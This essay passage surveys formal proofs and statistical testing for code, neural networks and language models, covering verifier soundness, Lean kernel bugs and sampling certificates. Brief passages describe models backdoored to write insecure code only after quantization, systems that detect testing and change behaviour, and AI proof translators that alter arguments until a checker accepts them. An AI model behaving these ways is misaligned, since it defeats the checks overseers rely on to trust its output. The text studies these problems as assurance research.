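Ladner and Althoff reach a similar conclusion through network verification. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in network, whose features have readable labels, to imitate one of the model's layers. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the stand-in's output can differ from the layer's output over a small region of inputs to that layer. For GPT-2 they obtained valid bounds at every layer, but the differences in the later layers are so large that the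 interpretations mean little. Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when someone rewords the sentence.

Verification fails partly because of GPT-2 itself. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. The claim that the model is robust to synonyms is false for those sentences, so even a better verifier could not prove it.

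### Claims that have proofs, and claims that do not

For models with up to 70 billion parameters, researchers have proved upper and lower bounds on the chance that a short answer to one prompt passes one automatic test. For models with up to seven billion, they have proved exact failure rates in closed tasks with at most a few hundred situations. Neither method depends on the size of the model, so a developer with enough computing power could apply both to the largest models in use today. Outsiders could not use BEAVER, which computes the bounds, on most of these models because it needs the probability of every likely next token, and companies that offer a model only as a service seldom reveal all of those probabilities.

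No one has proved that a usefully large language model's own behaviour satisfies a property for every prompt in an open-ended domain, such as all requests for medical advice. There are also no proofs that a whole model gives equivalent answers to every rewording of a question, and no useful bounds for page-long answers. Proofs based on an explanation of a model's internals cover entire domains, but so far only for networks about as capable as the seven-line program that finds the largest number in an array.

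## What every proof assumes

Every proof assumes that its specification, its models of the machine and the surrounding world, and its proof checker are correct. These make up its trusted base, and the proof gives no evidence about them. Code has a clear advantage over learned models for some of these parts but none for others.

### The specification

OSS-Verify, which proved that fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries never crash, takes its specifications from whatever calls those tests happen to make. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to show what this can miss. A program opens a stream of data, calls a read function as often as it likes, and closes the stream. Slightly simplified, the read function is:

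```
if (pos >= cap) return 0;
if (len > cap) len = cap;
copy len bytes, starting at data[pos], into buf;
pos = pos + len;
```

Here cap is the length of the stream, pos is how far the program has read, and len is the number of bytes it requests. The second line should limit a request to the remaining bytes, cap − pos, but it limits the request to cap.

The fuzz test opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once, and closes it. During that read, pos is 0, so cap − pos equals cap and the copy stays inside the stream. The proof that the test never crashes therefore succeeds for every input of up to 64 megabytes. But suppose another program reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time. The first read is fine and sets pos to 40. On the second read, pos and len are both below cap, so the function copies bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie outside the stream.

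The proof is correct, but it covers only one way of using the library. A contract for the read function would have exposed the bug. Its precondition would be 0 ≤ pos ≤ cap, and the copy is safe only if pos + len ≤ cap. The code guarantees only len ≤ cap, so the proof would fail at the copy.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of legal calls to a library. A proof about such a test covers every program that uses the library properly. The difficulty is defining "legal". Calls in random order would soon read from a stream that nobody had opened, and the crash would be the caller's fault. AI agents therefore extract the rules from the library's code and documentation. The team has released such tests for 29 libraries but left the proofs as a challenge to others. These proofs are harder than OSS-Verify's because they have to cover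 call sequences of any length.

A theorem can also exclude the faulty case through one of its assumptions. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a Lean verification of the core of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes a fault in one of the 62 instructions it covered. The instruction adds two numbers, sets the last bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 leaves out the middle step and then rejects any address that isn't a multiple of four. If the sum is 1,001, the RISC-V standard requires a jump to 1,000, but SP1 rejects it. The theorem about this instruction assumes that the sum is a multiple of four, which excludes every sum that SP1 gets wrong. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the fault. (Compilers almost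 never produce such jumps, so the practical harm was probably small.)

Better specifications would have caught both bugs, and people knew enough to write them. That isn't true of every task.

The complete specification for sorting is that the output contains the same elements as the input and no element is greater than the next. Writing such specifications still takes skill. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts spent several person-weeks specifying 164 short programming problems. One problem is to sort only the elements at positions divisible by three. Its specification requires that the elements are the same as before, that those at positions divisible by three are in order, and that the rest stay where they were. The best of six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote acceptable specifications for 28%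 of the problems. That figure probably understates the models' ability, because a specification counted as acceptable only if it came with proofs that it fits a set of test cases, and the same model completed those proofs for only 30% of the experts' specifications.

People can write only part of the specification for collision advisories. The ACAS Xu properties state what must or must not happen in certain regions, but they don't specify the right advisory for every encounter. One could require a network to agree with the original table at every grid point, but the table's scores come from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and from the penalties the designers assigned to collisions and needless alerts. Somebody still has to judge whether that model and those penalties were right.

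Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers specify that task with labelled photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition. The common substitute is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a training image not change the network's output. A network could satisfy that specification and still miss a person in a wheelchair if the training images included nothing similar.

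"Give harmless help" is harder still, because people disagree about what it means. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone in despair, and thoughtful people differ on how to answer it. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained people to compare a model's answers using written instructions, and these people agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A developer who uses an automatic test of harm, such as the toxicity classifier in the BEAVER experiments, takes one side in such disagreements.

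| Task | What people can write down | Done by code | Done by a learned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting a list | A complete rule | Quicksort | A network trained to sort |
| Advising on collisions | Rules for some encounters | The ACAS Xu tables | The ACAS Xu networks |
| Recognising a pedestrian | Labelled examples | Hand-written rules about edges and shapes | A vision network |
| Giving harmless help | Guidelines that people interpret differently | A scripted telephone helpline | A chatbot |

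It is tempting to conclude that specifications are what separates code from learned models:

1. A proof needs a specification.
2. The tasks that people give to code have specifications.
3. The tasks that people give to learned models do not.
4. Therefore people can verify code but not learned models.

A proof needs a specification, but the specification can cover a single property, as with ACAS Xu. Some conventional code can't be completely specified, such as a web browser or a spam filter made of hand-written rules. Learned models can have exact requirements. The rules of chess define exactly which moves a chess network may make, and a language model that writes proofs in Lean has one of the most precisely specified tasks in computing.

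The gap therefore depends mainly on the task. Writing a pedestrian detector by hand would not make it any easier to define a pedestrian, and a network trained to sort has to satisfy the same rule as quicksort. The gap seems to depend on the kind of system because developers use machine learning when they have examples but no rule.

Code still has one advantage, because a programmer has to break the task into parts, and many of the parts have specifications even when the whole does not. A hand-written detector might contain a function that calculates a pedestrian's speed from two sightings, and one can prove that function correct. Training does not produce parts like this. The absence of crashes can be specified for any code, but it is not a second advantage over small networks, which have it almost automatically because a forward pass is a fixed sequence of arithmetic.

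### The machine

In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley used a proof to develop a binary search. This method finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. The middle of the range from low to high is

mid = (low + high) / 2.

In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that a bug in this line had been in Java's standard library for about nine years. Java stores the positions as 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, the sum wraps round to about −1.6 billion, mid is negative, and the program crashes. The proof is correct for whole numbers, which have no maximum. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem.

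A standard remedy for code is to use a tool such as VST, which builds the limits of machine integers into the proof. An attempt to verify the search would then fail at the faulty line, as the proof about counting a linked list did.

Most proofs about neural networks are still where Bentley's was. They treat weights and scores as exact, while the deployed network rounds them to floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find counterexamples that a verifier had ruled out. Their method has three steps:

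1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Have the verifier find the altered image, within the allowed region, that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values of that image until rounding errors change the answer.

Researchers tried 64 images on two small classifiers, with five ways of carrying out the arithmetic. They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 combinations. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

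Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so their result does not mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are wrong. An obvious fix is to prove robustness to changes of 0.1 and claim it only for changes of 0.09999. They warn that nobody has shown such a margin to be enough, and that an attacker who controls the weights can magnify rounding errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose answers depend on the precision of the arithmetic. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. They added a node that computes this sum to a handwritten-digit classifier and used the result to switch the classifier between right and wrong answers. One version classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.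 Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested certified a network as robust around images that the network misclassifies at another precision.

The behaviour of other versions depends on the order in which numbers are added. On one GPU set-up, the same network gets 0.11% of images right when it processes them one at a time and 98.11% when it processes ten together. All the verifiers caught this version, but they all missed another that adds 512 ones, a huge number and its negative. The sum is 512 if the ones come first and 0 if the huge number comes first, because rounding then erases each 1. None of the eight environments tested added the numbers in an order that triggered the bad behaviour, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for such an order.

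A verifier can give valid guarantees for a deployed network if both use the same precision and add in the same order. Developers can also round all intermediate results to a grid so coarse that the errors disappear. Either way, they have to control exactly how the network runs. The meaning of a network file can also be vague. Cordeiro and colleagues found that in the standard format, ONNX, the documentation of one basic operation said only that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

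Language models are more exposed to this problem because companies and users often compress their weights to save memory. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) made models that behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once compressed with standard tools. A guarantee about the original model would not apply to the compressed one.

### The checker

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never give people much confidence in programs. Mathematicians trust a theorem, they wrote, because colleagues read its proof, teach it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. A proof about a program is long and dull, so nobody does this, and the proof has to be redone when someone changes the program.

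De Millo and colleagues were right that people wouldn't read such proofs, but with a proof assistant, people need to examine only the kernel and the theorem statement. Redoing a proof after a change is also much less of a burden when AI agents write it. But the kernel and the statement still need the kind of scrutiny De Millo and colleagues had in mind, and in 2026 both turned out to need more than they had received.

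On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted even though it was invalid. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's creator explains the error in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of data, and the kernel rewrites some complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. The rewriting dropped any part that nothing else in the definition referred to, so the kernel never checked that part. A user could put nonsense there and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reported a minimal example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

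The usual protection against such bugs is a second, independent kernel. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel for Lean, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Such cases appeared within days. OpenAI used an AI system to find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught them all. But Lean's release notes describe another bogus proof that both kernels accepted.

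Lean's developers responded by verifying the proof checker itself. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof's trusted base includes Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and the assumption that a form of set theory is consistent. A faulty compiler could also still break the finished program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, so that a compiler bug would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

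The assumption about set theory is slightly stronger than the one most mathematics needs. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) describe Lean's logic as consistent if and only if standard set theory stays consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (enormous infinite sets) added. This is probably the least worrying item in the trusted base for anyone verifying a program.

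Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people checked it with con-leche. He also says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether the statement is the intended one. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it. One is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The post gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

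```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof will pass. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

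Long definitions make the comparison harder. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

Another question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to find out. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The remaining questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes, are whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Xena author has no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail any of these tests, but he complains that people haven't run them all.

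Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is right. They report such a mismatch between the two proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem still holds, even though the Lean proof differs from the written one.

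Checking is much weaker for narrow learned models, since most network verifiers don't yet output proofs that a separate program could check. BEAVER's certificates for language models are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can recompute the sums of probabilities behind them.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate data across several servers, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, for example to store files or send messages. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. Because the bugs clustered around the proofs'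 assumptions, the researchers built a testing toolkit aimed at those places, and it detects 13 of the 16.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a more recent example of the same pattern. The program is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. The article's author removed the proofs and had Claude attack the code with fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code.

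It did find two bugs outside the proofs. The part of the library that opens archives had no proofs, and a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes it run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 to n. If n is close to the maximum of 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for a vast amount of data. This is the same mistake as in the binary search. The article compares the result to an older study of the CompCert compiler that found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified passes.

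Neural networks have a similar boundary. The surrounding program has to convert real quantities, such as a distance in feet, into the network's inputs, and the network's output scores into an action. A proof about the network carries over to the aircraft only if both conversions are correct. Cordeiro and colleagues list connecting proofs about a network to proofs about the surrounding program as one of the field's open problems.

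### The world

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but that a running program is a physical process, so whether it behaves as a theorem describes is an empirical question, as it would be for an engine. The article caused an uproar, and several verification researchers protested that it misrepresented their claims.

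Fetzer was right, as a matter of logic, that a proof shows a property of a running program only if the machine behaves like the model of it, and that only experience supports that condition. Machines mostly do behave like their models, but there are exceptions. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, as happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program could use this effect to alter data that, according to a correct proof about the software, it cannot reach.

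A computer is still an easy case, because engineers built it to match a simple description. Nobody designed the weather or the human body that way. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring such surroundings into the proof. Their framework has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
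- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that none occurs. The world model can also allow for its own uncertainty, for example by covering a range of possible outcomes.

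A modest version already exists for aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. In their world model, the intruder flies straight and the pilot follows advisories to climb or descend with at least a certain acceleration. Their specification is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They proved which advisories are safe under these assumptions, and found encounters in which the system's tables gave unsafe ones. This is much closer to a claim about safe flight than the head-on property is, although it doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

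Dalrymple and colleagues have much harder problems in mind, such as limiting the risk that a synthetic DNA sequence has harmful uses. The main objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. To predict what a new virus will do to a person, a model would need to represent the body in great detail. In 2022 a team led from the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to almost the fewest genes it can live with. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The prediction would also require data on the body's initial state. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Engineers can use a cruder model, but the proof then applies only to that model.

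One reply is to prove something narrower. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires comparing sequences with a list, without simulating a body. The goal is realistic, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

Another reply is that engineers can choose to build things that are easy to model. Bridge designers use simple models with generous safety margins instead of simulating every atom, and they avoid designs that those models can't handle. This is a good answer for locks, sensors and computer hardware. It works less well for systems whose effects depend on how people react, because engineers can't redesign people to make them easier to model.

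Physicists know the laws behind practically everything in daily life, as supporters also point out, but the objection doesn't depend on unknown laws. Engineers can't calculate the behaviour of an organ from particle physics, so they rely on approximations fitted to measurements. These give a useful estimate of the risk, but not the guarantee in the proposal's name.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, so the verifier is now the most advanced of the three components. More capable AI may also help to write world models, but it can't make up for missing measurements.

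Some harms occur in systems that nobody has described at all. A program might send only ordinary-looking requests and still trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server. Proving that this will never happen would require an exact description of every server the program can reach.

How much of the world a proof has to model depends on what the system can affect, not on how it was built. The ACAS Xu tables and networks choose from the same five advisories for the same aircraft, so a proof about safe flight needs the same world model for both. A proof about a language model that only picks one of three speeds for a drone needs a world model of about the same size. If the same language model runs a chatbot, its effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a model of that to use in a proof.

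## What testing can establish

Unlike a proof, a test runs the real system, so nobody has to write down how memory chips behave or how other aircraft fly (unless the test takes place in a simulator). But any conclusion about inputs the tester didn't try needs a statistical argument.

### The bound from tests without failures

Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. The chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is never more than e^(−pN). If p were 3/N or higher, this chance would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. A tester who sees all N tests pass can therefore state with 95% confidence that

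p < 3/N.

The 95% means that if the probability of failure p is 3/N or more, all N tests pass less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/N. One failure in the N tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/N.

The calculation is the same for any kind of system, regardless of the length of its code or its number of parameters. Three thousand tests on random encounters without a failure show that the failure rate, p, is below one in a thousand, whether the advisories come from the ACAS Xu tables, the ACAS Xu networks or a language model. If a language model samples its answers, p includes the chance of sampling a bad answer.

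Finding no failures in a small number of tests is weak evidence that failures are rare. Nazeri and colleagues ran language models on harmful requests with a budget of 1,000 tokens per run, enough for roughly 10 to 100 answers. In four of their experiments, sampling produced no harmful answers, but the upper limits on the probability of harm still ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. Using their own search method, they proved that Llama-3.2-3B gives a harmful answer to a request about making a bomb with probability at least 0.0000004. Sampling put the upper limit for that request at 0.05, so the true probability could be anywhere between those two values.

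### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators require catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft to be so unlikely that none should occur in the entire working life of all aircraft of a type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, which means a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. By the bound above, showing this through tests would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

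This argument predates modern machine learning. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made it about conventional code in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

Less extreme targets also require a lot of testing. Cars in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Showing that a self-driving car has at most one per billion miles would take three billion miles of driving without a fatal accident. For a chatbot, three million tests without a failure would establish a failure rate below one in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day.

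Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller figure for aircraft, 115,000 years, because they start from a weaker standard. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another n are about even. To see why, treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. After n clean hours, λ has the probability density n e^(−λn), and the chance of another n clean hours is

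∫ n e^(−λn) · e^(−λn) dλ = 1/2.

Even odds would be little comfort to the passengers.

Aircraft software gets approved anyway because engineers have also examined its design and have reasons to think it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident of this, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. An airline also doesn't need assurance for a billion hours at once. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, which ten copies of the software running continuously can complete in about six weeks. The first year of flying then provides evidence for the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs prior confidence that the software has no faults,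 and that even then the earliest users bear more risk.

Conventional code, narrow learned models and general language models differ greatly in how much confidence anyone can have in them before testing. For code, that confidence can come from reviews and proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding it requires infeasible for machine learning. That is too pessimistic for networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, where a proof can rule out particular faults without anyone understanding the network. For a large language model, little can replace the missing understanding, so confidence has to come mostly from test results.

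### What the bound assumes

The tests must sample the conditions of use in the proportions that occur in practice. Engineers call these proportions the *operational profile*. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that using the system "randomly" does not reproduce this profile. For example, picking ACAS Xu grid points at random gives every combination of speeds and angles the same weight, but some combinations are more common than others in real air traffic.

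Testing also depends on judging correctly whether each test passed. If the judge misses half of all failures, N tests with no reported failures show only that the failure rate is below about 6/N, with 95% confidence.

The tests must be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to a thousand. Some faults appear only after long operation. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 left powered on for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter in the generator software would overflow. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 248 days. A million one-hour tests would total more than a century of operation, but they would never reveal this fault if the system restarted before each one.

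Finally, the system must behave in use as it did in the tests. An update can change how any system behaves, and some systems can detect that they are being tested and could then behave differently.

A proof that covers every input needs no operational profile, because it doesn't matter how often each input occurs.

### Coverage of code and of neurons

Programmers often choose tests by looking at the code. *Structural coverage* measures how much of a program the tests exercise. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that they produce. For the most critical aircraft software, the industry standard DO-178C requires a stricter measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For "A and B and C", four tests are enough,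 one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

Full coverage does not mean that a program is correct. The faulty read function in the previous section has two decisions, whether the stream has ended and whether the request is longer than the whole stream. Three reads exercise both outcomes of each:

- On a new 64-byte stream, request 10 bytes.
- On another new 64-byte stream, request 100 bytes. The function cuts this to 64.
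- On the second stream, request anything again. The function returns 0 because the stream has ended.

All three reads are safe, every line has run, and branch coverage is 100%. The bug appears only when someone reads 40 bytes twice.

Coverage is still useful for finding gaps in the tests. If no test runs a line, either the tests have missed a case or the line does something that no requirement calls for. This works because a programmer usually writes a branch to handle a particular case.

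A forward pass through a network like those of ACAS Xu carries out the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test gives complete statement coverage. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of nodes that at least one test activates above some threshold. But nobody designed each node to handle a particular case, so activating a node doesn't show that the tests have covered any particular case.

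In the earlier two-node network, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the claim that y never exceeds 0.9 is false, because y is 1 at (1, 0). But the claim passes tests at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), where y is 0.5. These two inputs give complete neuron coverage, since each node is on for one and off for the other. In a larger network, a few inputs can switch every node on and off while leaving nearly all combinations of states untested. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that tests generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural.

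### When the data change

Any system can fail when it is used in conditions its tests didn't cover. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and the value overflowed.

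With code, an engineer can write this limit as a precondition and check whether the new trajectory respects it. Nobody can write the corresponding precondition for an image classifier, because nobody knows which features of the training pictures the classifier depends on. Even a careful copy of the original conditions can differ in ways that affect accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

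A network can also learn a shortcut that works only where its data came from. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one of these systems than in another, so recognising the hospital helped predict the disease. This shortcut would raise a network's score on X-rays from the same hospitals, however many were tested.

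### Sampling certificates for language models

Since 2024 several groups have used this kind of statistics to give language models what they call certificates. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Write a program that generates random prompts from a defined distribution.
2. Draw N prompts independently and run the model on each.
3. Have an automatic judge mark each answer as acceptable or not.
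4. From the number of acceptable answers, compute a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which extends the bound for clean tests to any number of failures.

Early certificates covered whether a model treats prompts about men and women differently when random manipulative text precedes them. Later ones covered whether an AI agent picks the right tool and whether a model gives a harmful answer at any point in a conversation. To test conversations, the program links harmful questions that have related meanings, then asks the model a random chain of linked questions.

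Lumos is a programming language for writing such generators. Because a Lumos program draws the prompts itself, the tests are independent and their distribution is known exactly. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test two models that accept images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated road scenes. They drew 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

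| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

A certificate for clear weather would be badly misleading in rain. For Qwen2-VL's right turns, the two intervals are nearly 70 points apart.

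The intervals are precise, but their meaning depends on the questions. A right turn was possible in every scene, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result in rain a critical safety risk, but its typical mistake was to advise against turning because of poor visibility, which would make a car wait. Llava's mistakes about stopping are more worrying. In one scene it answered that the road was clear when a barrier was straight ahead.

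Sampling settings are part of the conditions of use too. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured how often two small models withhold private email addresses when random manipulative text precedes the request. With one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval for this rate was 94–99% for both models. When they used BEAVER to bound the probability over all possible answers, the average interval fell to 39–90% for Llama-3.2-3B and 52–76% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which exclude some possible answers.

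No generator reproduces the questions people will ask a general-purpose chatbot, and those questions change as people discover new uses. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much error rates can change when the questions do. The researchers had models state their confidence in each answer and withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds for an error rate of at most 20% on ARC, a collection of school science questions, then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B was wrong about half the time.

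*Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a method for certifying models with imperfect automatic judges, but notes that the certificates inherit any bias in the human labels used for calibration. It advises against relying on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

Adversarial users create a different problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model fail, a thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it once can keep using it. Testers can instead sample from a distribution of known attacks. With 300 adversarial prompts per task, Wadhwa and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the attacks in their distribution were risky for every model and task. However, a good result on known attacks would not cover attacks that people invent later.

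### Forecasting rare failures

A thousand tests without a failure don't show whether the first failure will come after ten thousand requests or ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this by measuring the probability that a query produces a bad answer, which is often tiny but not zero. This gives more information per test than recording whether one answer was bad.

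The riskiest query in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one. Let Q(n) be the bad-answer probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that log(−log Q(n)) falls roughly linearly with log n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies log Q(n) by about the same factor.

Suppose a test with 1,000 queries gives Q(100) = 10^−6 and Q(1,000) = 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, Q(10,000) is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and Q(100,000) is about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

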